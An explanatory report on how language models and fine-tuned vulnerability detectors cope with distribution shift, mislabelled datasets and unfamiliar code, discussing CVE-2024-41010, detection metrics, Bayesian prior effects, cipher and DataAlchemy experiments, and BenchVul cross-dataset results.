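# How Language Models Cope with Incomplete or Mismatched Training Data in Security Work

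## What is mismatched training data, and why does security work produce so much of it?

Large language models learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and code. Developers and security teams use them to look for flaws in software, sort alerts and examine malicious programs. The models tend to do best on material that resembles what they learned from. The mix of text and code a model learned from, including how common each kind of item was, is called its training distribution. A mismatch occurs when the material a model meets in use differs from that mix. Security work constantly produces mismatches because much of the code that needs checking is private, and the flaws most worth finding are often ones that nobody has written about. Test results conflict on how much this hurts the models' performance.

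### How a language model gets its training

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, short chunks that may be a word, part of a word or a bracket. It is trained by next-token prediction. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training algorithm then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.1 when p = 0.9 and about 4.6 when p = 0.01. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, to make the penalty a little smaller. Because the penalties add up over all the training text, a pattern that occurs a million times counts for far more than one that occurs twice, and some critics argue from this that the models must fail on unusual inputs.

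Developers first train a language model on a large, varied body of material, much of it from the internet. This stage, called pretraining, exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for one task. For finding security flaws, that dataset usually consists of program functions, each labeled "vulnerable" or "safe".

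Every model also has a training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered its training data. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026), which tests models on Linux code, lists a cutoff of December 2023 for Meta's Llama 3.1 and June 2024 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Developers do not always publish the date, and Zibaeirad and Vieira had to infer the one for Alibaba's Qwen3, partly from its month of release. A cutoff limits what the model's weights can hold, but users can still give the model newer material or connect it to a search engine.

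### One flaw, from report to record

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an attacker cross a security boundary, for instance to take over a machine where they have only an ordinary account. CVE-2024-41010, a flaw in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is a good example because the mistake is tiny.

The kernel handles network traffic with components called queueing disciplines, which an administrator can replace while the system runs. Each keeps some of its data in a block of memory named `tcx_entry`, which the kernel must not free while anything still uses it. The programmers had tracked this with a true/false flag. Creating the first component sets the flag to true, and setting up a replacement that shares the same block leaves it true. When the old component shuts down, it sets the flag to false, and the kernel frees the memory although the new component still depends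 on it. Later, the new component's clean-up code accesses the freed memory. This is called a use-after-free, and it is dangerous because an attacker may be able to choose what fills the freed space.

The fix, or patch, turned the flag into a counter. *CVE-2024-41010 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes how the count goes from 0 to 1 with the first component, rises to 2 during the swap, falls back to 1 when the old component goes, and reaches 0 only at the end. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns against patches that block one known way of exploiting a flaw without fixing its root cause. The NVD entry gives one sequence that triggers the bug and mentions variants, and the counter handles all of them.

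No one could find this error by reading a single file. The function that sets the flag is in `sch_ingress.c` and looks correct, but `tcx.h` declares the flag as a true/false value, which cannot count. Yet studies normally judge code one function at a time. Li, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, cite a survey in which 88% of studies on machine learning for vulnerability detection framed the task that way. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) argues that researchers have underrated the models because they tested them without the surrounding code.

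Two public lists catalogue such flaws. The CVE list has one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability (CVE Program, *About CVE*). The Linux team reserved a CVE number for this flaw on 12 July 2024 and published the record on 17 July (CVE Program, *CVE-2024-41010*, 2024). Information about the flaw was already out by 8 July, when the kernel developer Fastabend (2024) replied to the proposed patch on a public mailing list. The CWE list classifies types of weakness, and this flaw belongs to CWE-416, Use After Free. The code before and after the fix makes up a vulnerable–patched pair. Testers use such pairs to see whether a model reacts to the flaw or only to the look of the code around it.

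### What shifts, exactly

Let x stand for an input, such as the text of a function, and y for the right answer, "vulnerable" or "safe". P(x, y) is how often each combination of input and answer turns up. Distribution shift means that this differs between training and use:

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs in kind or frequency from the training data, and in-distribution otherwise. The label depends on how specifically the input is described. CVE-2024-41010 was new to any model with a 2023 cutoff, but it was also a use-after-free in C code, which is a familiar type of flaw. CSET notes that most flaws researchers discover each year are variants of known patterns and that new classes of vulnerability are uncommon. This is a good reason to expect models to cope with unrecorded flaws, and much of the disagreement about this is over whether a new instance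 of an old pattern should count as unfamiliar.

Because P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), the inputs x can shift while the rule linking them to the answers y stays the same. Li and colleagues compared public datasets of vulnerable code and found that memory errors dominate BigVul and PrimeVul, while CleanVul and SafeCoder lean heavily towards web flaws such as SQL injection, where an attacker enters database commands into a form field. A detector trained on BigVul and then used on an online shop's code receives different inputs, though what makes code unsafe has not changed.

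The frequency of flaws, P(y), can also change between training and deployment. Devign, a dataset often used for fine-tuning, labels 45.5% of its functions "vulnerable", compared with 4.6% in PrimeVul. A detector trained on Devign and deployed on ordinary code may therefore flag far too many functions. Researchers sometimes alter this frequency deliberately. Zibaeirad and Vieira repeated PrimeVul's vulnerable examples 15 to 20 times in training because the dataset contains so few of them.

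The hardest change to notice is in what counts as a flaw, P(y | x), where the same code gets a different label. The Linux kernel team proposed a new policy on CVE numbers in February 2024. According to the kernel documentation, almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, so as a precaution the team assigns a number to any bug fix it identifies. A dataset built from CVE records will then label some code as vulnerable that would previously have been treated as having an ordinary bug.

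Security researchers call distribution shift over time concept drift, as when new malware stops resembling the old. Drift occurs even within one project. In Zibaeirad and Vieira's kernel samples, weaknesses in resource handling, which include use-after-free, made up 43.3% of the flaws up to 2024 and 60.2% of those from 2025. Some of that increase may come from the new recording policy or the smaller 2025 sample rather than from a change in how people write kernel code.

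### Data that is missing and data that misleads

Training data is incomplete when a language, product or flaw type is absent or rare. Mismatched data, in the narrower sense, is plentiful but mislabeled, out of date or from another setting. Collecting more of the same kind of data can help when data is incomplete, but not when it is mismatched.

Private code is the clearest case of missing data. A bank's payment system may use a common programming language, but its internal libraries and the rules for calling them safely have never been on the public internet. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models tend to perform worse on prompts in languages other than English, which are less common in training datasets.

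A flaw disclosed after the cutoff is also missing. GPT-4.1-mini's training data ended in June 2024, a few weeks before the CVE-2024-41010 fix appeared. Sometimes the category itself is new. In November 2024 the CWE Program added CWE-1427, for software that passes unsafe input into a language model's prompt. Llama 3.1's training data cannot include code labeled with that number, though it may well include discussion of the problem under its popular name, prompt injection. Rare weaknesses are a milder form of the same problem. Li and colleagues merged seven public datasets and counted the 25 weaknesses that the CWE Program ranks as most dangerous. The most common, improper input validation, outnumbered the rarest, passwords and keys written into the program, by 166 to 1, though a leaked password can do as much damage as any flaw on the list.

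Wrong labels are the standard example of misleading data. Li and colleagues cite earlier audits in which between 20% and 71% of the labels in widely used vulnerability datasets were inaccurate. At one stage of cleaning, they also removed 94% of BigVul's pairs because the "vulnerable" and "fixed" versions were identical. Labels can also become outdated. When checked against the National Vulnerability Database as of December 2024, the CWE tags were up to date for about 75% of PrimeVul's samples and only 43% of DiverseVul's. The CWE list itself keeps changing. The CWE Program's *News & Events* (2026) announced version 5.0 on 28 October 2026, which lists 956 weaknesses, with 16 new ones and three retired. Older datasets that use CWE-377, Insecure Temporary File, now point to one of the retired categories.

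### Why security has so much of it

Other fields also have gaps and bad labels in their data, but security differs partly because some people gain from the mismatch. Malware authors, for example, rewrite their programs once a detector catches them. A similar but less obvious mismatch arises in ordinary software because tools and reviewers remove well-known mistakes first, so the flaws that remain in mature code are likely to be less typical.

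Examples of flaws are also scarce. Even PrimeVul, a dataset built to study vulnerabilities, is more than 95% safe code, and the rest is divided among the different types of weakness, leaving few examples of the rare ones.

Secrecy adds to the problem. Companies guard their code and incident records. In *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, Le (2026) recalls an early study of why information-security research was so scarce, whose main result was its own failed attempt to collect data from firms. Model developers are secretive too. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) point out that many no longer disclose in detail what they trained on; OpenAI described GPT-4's data in a single vague phrase. As a result, outsiders often can't check whether a piece of code is in-distribution or whether the model has already seen the answer to a test.

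The labels come from fix records. To save effort, researchers look up the change that fixed a CVE, collect the functions it touched, and label them automatically. But programmers often tidy up, rename things and adjust neighbouring code in the same change. In popular datasets, Zibaeirad and Vieira found 51 "safe" labels on surrounding functions for each function that held the root cause, all under the same CVE number. Among 281 dataset samples whose CVEs also appear in their own hand-checked collection, about 30% had the wrong CWE tag, often because the tag named a symptom instead of the cause. That share is only a rough guide to the full datasets, since it comes from the overlap alone. The method can also go wrong when nobody makes a mistake, as CVE-2024-41010 shows. The fix changes a line in `ingress_init`, so a function-level dataset would label the old version of that function vulnerable.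 The actual error is in a type declaration outside any function, so the dataset would leave it out.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Four measures come up in nearly every test of a detector. Suppose one examines 1,000 functions, 50 of which contain a flaw:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed functions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound functions | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

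The base rate is the share of real cases among everything examined, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 40 of 100, or 40%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.53. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 93%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 95%. Precision changes with the base rate, so the precision measured on a test set may not hold on a company's own code.

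F1 can also mislead. In a test made of vulnerable–patched pairs, half the functions are vulnerable, so a detector that flags every function gets 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 0.67. Zibaeirad and Vieira ran GraphCodeBERT, an older and much smaller code model, on their pre-2025 kernel samples that were short enough for it to process. It reached an F1 of 0.615, with an accuracy of 50.5%.

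## Why would a model that predicts likely outputs fail on unusual inputs?

Doubts about using machine learning in security are older than language models. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson set out to explain why hardly anyone running a real network used the results of years of research on machine learning for intrusion detection, the job of spotting break-ins from network traffic. At the time, machine learning was doing well at recommending products and filtering spam.

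Sommer and Paxson thought intrusion detection suited machine learning less well than tasks such as recommending books or filtering spam. Machine learning is good at finding things that resemble past examples. A shop recommends a book because customers with similar tastes bought it, and a spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail. Intrusion researchers instead trained systems on normal traffic and had them raise an alarm at whatever looked different, hoping to catch attacks nobody had seen before. Since nobody can supply examples of those attacks, such a system has to treat everything missing from its picture of normal traffic as suspect. This is the "closed world" of the paper's title, and it works only if the picture is close to complete, which real traffic is too varied to allow. Mistakes also do more harm in intrusion detection. A bad book recommendation is easily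 ignored, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be ruinous.

A language model starts from a somewhat better position than the intrusion detectors because its training data includes flawed code, fixes and accounts of past attacks along with ordinary code. For a known type of flaw, it has examples of both classes, as the spam filter does. It faces the same problem as the intrusion detectors only when nobody has described that type of flaw.

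### Rules and resemblances

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has made a broader version of the argument since the 1990s. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), he says that neural networks can generalise within their training distribution but that their generalisations tend to break down outside it. His first evidence came from 1998 experiments in which small three-layer networks handled modest departures from their training examples but made systematic errors on larger ones. In a 2024 essay, *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he calls this the outlier problem and notes that it is now often called distribution shift.

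Marcus's examples contrast following a rule with spotting a resemblance. An English speaker can immediately put the invented verb "outgorbachev" in the past tense, because adding -ed works whatever the verb sounds like. A driver who has never seen an overturned double trailer still knows not to run into it. Marcus cites a crash involving such a trailer. According to an outside expert, the car's software had no training pictures of one and could not tell what it was. Marcus argues that neural networks lack a good way to learn rules general enough to cover cases like these.

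Software security also has rules of this kind, such as "never use memory after freeing it", which holds in every program, however unusual. If a model has learned the rule and can work out what a piece of code does, it can still find violations in an unfamiliar codebase, only more slowly. If it has only learned what use-after-free bugs usually look like, its success depends on how closely a new bug resembles the ones it has seen.

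Marcus writes that generative AI will fail if things are "far enough from the space of trained examples", but he gives no way to measure that distance. This weakens his argument, because any success can be classed as near the examples and any failure as far from them. Some of his evidence also has other explanations. He cites a study by Apple researchers of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs. A version of Claude solved it less than 80% of the time with seven discs and almost never with eight. Marcus concedes that many people also fail at eight discs. The rules are the same for eight discs as for four, so the failures may have little to do with unfamiliar content and may instead occur because a longer task gives more chances to make a mistake.

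### How a strong prior can outweigh the evidence

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, offer a more exact account. Autoregression is another name for next-token prediction, and their starting point is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with background expectations:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The left side is the probability of an output given the input, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right, the likelihood, measures how well the input fits that output. The second, the prior, is how common the output is in general, regardless of the input. A system that has learned to produce the most probable continuation of a text should behave as if it multiplied the two. McCoy and colleagues argue that a language model should show the same tendencies as this calculation, without claiming that it performs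 the calculation internally.

For some tasks, the prior should be irrelevant. A simple cipher has only one correct decoding, so the likelihood alone should determine the answer. But a trained model rarely estimates the likelihood perfectly, so it treats several decodings as possible to some degree and leans towards the most common one. In one test, GPT-4 had to decode a sentence containing the made-up name "Annathon" and wrote "Annabeth". A model reading code could make a similar mistake by treating an unusual line as the common line it resembles.

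To apply this arithmetic to vulnerabilities, suppose, with invented numbers, that a pattern such as using a pointer after a call that sometimes frees it occurs in 50% of vulnerable functions and 5% of safe ones. Finding the pattern therefore multiplies the odds that a function is vulnerable by ten. Suppose also that 2% of the functions in the model's training data were vulnerable, but 30% are vulnerable in the neglected codebase it is now examining.

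| Per 1,000 functions | Training data | Local codebase |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions | 20 | 300 |
| Vulnerable functions with the pattern | 10 | 150 |
| Safe functions with the pattern | 49 | 35 |
| Chance that a function with the pattern is vulnerable | 17% | 81% |

The model assigns a probability of about 17% that a function with the pattern is vulnerable, but the correct figure is about 81%. If it classifies a function as vulnerable only when that probability is above 50%, it will classify all 185 functions with the pattern as safe, including the 150 that are vulnerable.

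The error in this example comes entirely from applying a 2% prior to code where the rate is 30%. On code like the training data, 17% is exactly right, and a model that ignored the prior and reported odds of ten to one would raise far too many alarms. A mismatched prior can also make the estimate too high. A detector that had absorbed a prior of 45.5%, the share of vulnerable functions in the Devign dataset, would put the same function at 89%. In code where one function in twenty is vulnerable, the correct figure would be 34%.

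A wrong prior does limited damage for two reasons. In the example, the model's odds are too low by a factor of 21 for every function, so the functions stay in the right order from most to least suspicious and only the cut-off is in the wrong place. Strong evidence also outweighs the prior. If the evidence favoured "vulnerable" by a thousand to one, the 2% prior would give a 95% probability and the 30% prior 99.8%, and the verdict would be the same.

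A badly estimated likelihood does more harm. Suppose the flaw is a misuse of a bank's internal library, whose rules the model has never seen. The flawed code looks no better or worse to the model than any other, so reading it doesn't change the model's estimate. Even with the correct prior, the model reports 30% for both the flawed function and the one next to it. Adjusting the cut-off can't help, because the model doesn't rank one above the other. Marcus's argument is mainly about this second kind of failure. McCoy and colleagues' formula shows why the two kinds tend to occur together: the less a model can infer from the input, the more its answer depends on what is common.

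Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that one morning in January 2026, ChatGPT flatly denied that the United States had captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, although news outlets were already reporting it. The error seems to have come from both the text written before the event, which made the capture look very unlikely, and the chatbot's apparent failure to take in any of the new reports. Perplexity's search assistant made the same mistake, but Claude and Google's system did not, so having a training cutoff was not enough to cause the error. The outcome depended on whether the fresh evidence reached the model and how much weight it got.

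### What the tests of this idea found

McCoy and colleagues tested their prediction in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took 100 sentences from a news site and made a less probable version of each by swapping in unlikely words. They then enciphered the sentences by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet and asked the models to decode them. GPT-4 got 51% right when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding procedure is the same for both.

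The researchers also varied how common the task was. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one letter and 76% with a shift of three, the cipher Julius Caesar used, but only 2% with a shift of two, which is rare online. It sorted words alphabetically with 80% accuracy and in reverse with 32%. To check whether reverse order was simply harder, the researchers also tested sorting numbers, and GPT-4 did almost equally well in either direction, at 82% and 80%. In a large sample of web text, mentions of ascending and descending order for numbers were about equally common, whereas mentions of alphabetical order outnumbered mentions of reverse alphabetical order by about 150 to 1.

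The shift of 13 is by far the most common in that web sample, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of documents from their sample. That is plausible, but the argument is hard to test in general, because outsiders have to guess at the training distribution and can adjust the guess when a result does not fit.

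The paper claims that unlikely cases are harder for language models than likely ones, and expressly does not claim that models cannot do them. Most of its tests used the simplest possible prompts, without asking the model to work step by step, because the aim was only a fair comparison between two conditions. The figures are therefore poor evidence of the best GPT-4 could do, let alone of what later models can do.

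In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same team (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. They found much better scores but the same pattern of higher accuracy on likelier answers. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ran from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. On rare versions of tasks, o1 improved so much that the gap with common versions seemed to vanish. For example, it correctly formed acronyms from the second letter of each word 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4.

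To see whether the tests had become too easy, the team made some of them harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was again better at alphabetical than at reverse order. With a shift of 12 letters instead of 13, it did about as well on likely sentences but worse on less likely ones. OpenAI reports how many tokens o1 uses in its hidden working, and the model used more of them on unlikely answers, and in some tasks on rare variants, even where its accuracy was the same. Unusual cases therefore often took o1 more work but only sometimes led to wrong answers.

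Published evidence on newer models is less direct. The March 2026 revision of *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) still illustrates the effect with GPT-4. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was 97% accurate when the answer was 30 and 17% accurate when it was 29, a number that people write less often.

The closest recent tests vary something other than the probability of the answer. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) used a child's puzzle: Alice has some brothers and some sisters, so how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is always Alice's sisters plus Alice. Changing only the numbers took a 2023 version of GPT-4 from nearly always right to nearly always wrong. Easier questions built from the same parts caused no such swings, so the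 wording and arithmetic are unlikely to be the cause. Reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had better average accuracy, but it still varied widely with the numbers. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested language models on probability problems. Average accuracy was 0.96 on standard exercises and 0.59 on problems with counterintuitive answers, where models that reasoned explicitly generally did better. The models seem to have given familiar answers instead of following the details of the question. But counterintuitive problems also fool people, so the drop reflects difficulty as well as unfamiliarity.

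### A world with only two operations

Developers' secrecy about training data limits all of these tests. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by building the training data themselves. "Chain of thought" means the steps written out by a reasoning model, or by an ordinary model told to think step by step. Their environment, DataAlchemy, consists of short strings of letters and, in the main experiments, two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places on, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Together, in that order, they turn CODE into PBQR and then BQRP. The researchers trained models from scratch on such strings, with each intermediate step written out, and then tested them on sequences of operations that resembled the training data to varying degrees.

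The models got every string completely right when the test used the same sequences as the training, but they almost always failed on a new combination of familiar parts. After learning "replace, replace", "replace, move" and "move, replace", they had a success rate of 0.01% on "move, move". They got the intermediate step right and then gave the wrong final answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models fell back on the most similar sequence they had seen. The Bayesian account would predict this, since a "move" in first place was always followed by a "replace" in the training data, and this expectation overrode an explicit instruction to move again.

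In another variant, models trained on "replace, move" and tested on "move, replace" always reached the right answer but always by the wrong steps. The two operations give the same result in either order, so the models could follow the order they were trained on and still be correct. This result is relevant to later questions about whether models give the right reasons.

In *GPT-5* (2025), a post about the OpenAI model, Marcus wrote that the study "fully vindicates" what he had said for nearly thirty years, that it showed the same weakness in the latest models, and that "distribution shift has never been solved". The study does not support the claim about the latest models. Its from-scratch models had between 62,000 and 3 billion weights and were trained only on letter strings. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two existing mid-sized open models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and saw similar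 trends, but they deliberately picked a task on which these models initially gave random answers. That experiment shows how far a skill spreads from a narrow fine-tuning set. It is much weaker evidence of how a large model uses what it learned from trillions of words of varied text, in which doing the same thing twice is common.

The study also includes a theorem, and it is easy to read too much into it. Writing R for average error, B for the largest possible error on one item and Δ for the distance between the training and test distributions (from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap), it states that, with high probability,

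R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows

This is an upper limit on the error, and it guarantees good results when the test resembles the training data. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the middle term alone equals B, the worst possible error, and the limit no longer guarantees anything. The theorem therefore doesn't show that models must fail far from their training data. Nobody can calculate Δ for a commercial model, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, because its training data is secret.

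DataAlchemy therefore applies most directly to small detectors whose only training on vulnerabilities comes from one dataset. But the researchers' models quickly learned the missing kind of example when fine-tuned on a mixture that contained only about 15 of them in every 100,000 examples.

### Where the argument can break

Critics argue that language models will miss the vulnerabilities most worth finding. They reason that these flaws are unlike earlier ones, and that models, which learn by predicting text about earlier flaws, will therefore give the right answer a low probability. People who think models are good at this work have disputed every part of this argument.

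The most common reply is that new flaws resemble old ones. CSET argues that because most are variants of known patterns, a model's tendency to reflect its training data "can be a strength" here. Vulnerability researchers themselves spend much of their time looking for new instances of old mistakes, which is pattern matching at scale. Sommer and Paxson would have little to object to on this point, since a tool that is good at finding similarities should be good at finding variants. CSET's further claim that there is no shortage of well-labelled vulnerability data is weaker, because auditors have found many wrong labels in the standard datasets. CSET also lists exceptions, including flaws in business logic. Code that lets a shop's customer apply the same refund twice, for example, may look ordinary, and is wrong only because of what the business intended.

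Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities professionally, argues in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) that a shortage of expert attention has protected much software. Skilled people study browsers and phones, where a working attack is valuable, and ignore routers, printers and hospital systems. If he is right, many unrecorded flaws in neglected software are ordinary and remain unfound because nobody has looked for them. The argument is less convincing for mature, heavily reviewed code, where most typical mistakes have already been fixed.

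A flaw that a model has never seen may still combine ideas it has seen. The security blogger devansh writes in *On LLMs and vulnerability research* that many bugs that feel new are familiar ideas combined in an unusual place, such as where two components interpret the data passed between them differently. Ptacek gives an example from Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for building websites. Rails accepted requests in a format called YAML, its YAML reader would create any kind of program object a request specified, and creating certain objects could run code the attacker had chosen. Each fact was fairly harmless alone, but together they let strangers take over websites. Ptacek believes that a model trained on the world's open-source web code has already learned all three facts.

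A model can know the relevant facts and still fail to combine them. DataAlchemy's strongest evidence against the optimists is that its models knew both operations perfectly but failed on a new pairing of them. Large models have had far more varied training and may have learned to combine things in general. The results for o1 suggest this but don't settle it, because o1 had little trouble with rare versions of familiar tasks until the researchers made them harder. Zhao and colleagues also cite work finding that models generalise reliably when the old and new problems share an underlying structure, as variants of a known flaw usually do.

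Ptacek's larger argument is that a model can find a flaw by searching, even if it gives the right answer a low probability. He describes finding a vulnerability as two jobs: matching code against known types of bug, then working out whether an attacker can reach the faulty code. Models have learned the documented types of bug and how the parts of large programs connect. An agent, which is a language model run in a loop with tools for reading files and running programs, can test whether an attack works and keep searching without getting bored.

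Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote a script that starts an agent from each file in a project in turn, always with the same short request to find an exploitable flaw. A second round of runs then checks each report. The repeated runs explore different possibilities because a model's output is partly random and each run starts from a different file. If a single run has a 17% chance of raising the right suspicion, twenty independent runs have about a 98% chance of raising it at least once.

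Repeated runs help only if each run has a reasonable chance of finding the flaw. If that chance is one in ten thousand, twenty runs raise it to only about 0.2%. Runs of the same model also aren't independent, because they share the same blind spots, and each extra run produces false suspicions that a person or program must check. The case for repeated runs is therefore strongest for flaws to which the model assigns a low but not negligible probability, and which can be confirmed by running the code. Anthropic used this approach to find hundreds of unrecorded flaws, which suggests that many flaws are of this kind.

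Some language models no longer learn by prediction alone. OpenAI also trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results, so a correct answer is rewarded even if its text is improbable. McCoy and colleagues left later training stages out of their 2023 analysis on the grounds that pretraining is much longer, but they accept in their o1 paper that a full account must cover every kind of training. devansh argues that "next-token prediction" is no longer a useful description of what these systems can do. The o1 results support a more modest version of that claim, since the extra training raised scores greatly but o1 still did better when the correct answer was more probable. McCoy and colleagues suggest this might be because the model still writes its reasoning one probable token at a time and, if it weighs several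 lines of reasoning, may prefer the one that ends in a more familiar-looking answer.

Security work suits this kind of training unusually well because an exploit either works or does not, which gives a clear reward. But relying on that reward limits the training distribution to problems with checkable answers. A flaw in a company's refund rules cannot be checked automatically unless someone first writes down what the rules should be.

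In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), Marcus explains the success of coding agents by arguing that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is not a pure language model. Leaked source code showed a large piece of conventional software at its centre, with 486 branch points, and Marcus takes this as vindication of his view that neural networks need help from explicit rules. This narrows his criticism to language models working alone. He and Ptacek credit different parts of the same product. Carlini ran his script through Claude Code, so the conventional software was there, but Ptacek stresses how little Carlini added to it, with none of the specialist analysis tools that Ptacek had expected an agent to need. The presence of many if-then branches does not show that they are responsible for finding the bugs. Testing that would require running the same model with and without its tools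 on the same unfamiliar code.

The objection Ptacek takes most seriously comes from someone he calls the smartest vulnerability researcher he knows. The researcher agrees that agents will produce working attacks on almost everything, but regards these as variations on well-documented themes. Many techniques have never been published, and it is unclear whether models can work them out for themselves. The critics' argument is still strong here, because a model can't learn what nobody wrote down by predicting text and would have to discover it by trial. Ptacek accepts that this may leave room for human experts at the very top of the field. He doubts that such techniques account for much of the work, because the findings with the most impact in his own career tended to be the boring ones.

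## What happens when a detector trained on one vulnerability dataset meets other code?

Ptacek and the critics are arguing about large general-purpose models. In much academic work on vulnerability detection, researchers fine-tune smaller models on a set of labelled functions and use them only as detectors. Such a detector learns about vulnerabilities mostly from one dataset, so its performance should suffer more than a general-purpose model's when it is run on code that differs from that dataset.

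### How researchers train and test a detector

Fine-tuning uses the same penalty as pretraining, −log p, but p is now the probability that the model gives to a function's label, which has only two possible values. The penalty depends only on the label, so a model that answers "vulnerable" because of a freed pointer scores no better than one that answers "vulnerable" because the function is long.

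For models with billions of weights, researchers often use a cheaper method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small correction to it:

W_new = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so training changes only 65,536 numbers. Freezing W also helps preserve what the model learned in earlier training.

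To test the detector, researchers hold back part of the dataset, often 10% or 15%. This shows whether the model merely memorised individual functions, but not whether it learned anything about flaws, because the held-back part has the same quirks as the rest. If most of a dataset's vulnerable functions come from device drivers and most of its safe ones come from elsewhere, the model can use "looks like driver code" as a shortcut, a surface feature that correlates with the right answer without causing it. The shortcut works as well on the held-back functions as on the training ones, but stops working on a codebase that consists entirely of drivers. Duplicates inflate the score further when copies of one function end up in both the training and held-back parts.

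Researchers have known about this problem for some years. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier findings. Risse and Böhme showed that detectors relied on features irrelevant to the label, such as variable names and statements that never run. Language models later tested on PrimeVul's vulnerable–patched pairs consistently failed to tell the two versions apart. Even so, researchers still largely evaluate pre-trained detectors on data like their training data, according to *Evaluating the Out-of-Domain Generalization in Source Code Vulnerability Detection* (Viet, 2026). *Data and Context Matter*, a paper on making detectors generalise, describes their failure on unseen codebases as a fundamental limitation.

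### An outside test for eight datasets

Li and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison (figures here are from the January 2026 version of their study). Besides the wrong labels and outdated CWE tags, they found many duplicates. The seven public datasets they merged held 304,726 vulnerable–patched pairs, but only 100,736 remained after they removed repeated pairs and pairs whose two halves were identical. More than half of the pairs in one dataset, CVEfixes, were exact repeats. Datasets also overlap. DiverseVul contains 71% of PrimeVul's samples, so training on DiverseVul and testing on PrimeVul is hardly an independent test.

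The BenchVul benchmark covers 21 categories of weakness, which are the CWE Program's 25 most dangerous with overlapping categories removed. Each category has 50 vulnerable functions, along with their fixed versions. The flaw had to be visible to a reviewer within a single function. Only 190 real examples passed review, so language models wrote the other 860. One instance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented an application and a way to attack it, another wrote the flawed code, a third repaired it and a fourth compared the two versions. GPT-4o then checked each pair, and a person reviewed them all. When seven researchers rechecked 275 pairs, they accepted 92%.

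Of the 190 real examples, 149 are SQL injection, operating-system command injection or cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser. None of the 190 is a memory error, so BenchVul tests detectors on those only with synthetic code.

Li and colleagues trained five models on each dataset's older code and kept the newer code for that dataset's own test. Half the functions in every test were vulnerable, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, generally the strongest of the five. The "genuine fixes" column gives the share of pairs in which the code change actually fixed a vulnerability, according to various audits. TitanVul is the team's own cleaned dataset.

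| Training data | Genuine fixes | Own test | BenchVul, real | BenchVul, synthetic | BenchVul, C/C++ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25% | 0.703 | 0.493 | 0.524 | 0.517 |
| VulnPatchPairs | 36% | 0.562 | 0.543 | 0.537 | 0.563 |
| CVEfixes | 52% | 0.518 | 0.837 | 0.702 | 0.746 |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 0.538 | 0.654 | 0.720 | 0.763 |
| PrimeVul | 86% | 0.539 | 0.545 | 0.703 | 0.740 |
| CleanVul | 91% | 0.569 | 0.790 | 0.754 | 0.781 |
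| TitanVul | 94% | 0.590 | 0.881 | 0.785 | 0.782 |
| SafeCoder | not given | 0.531 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.602 |

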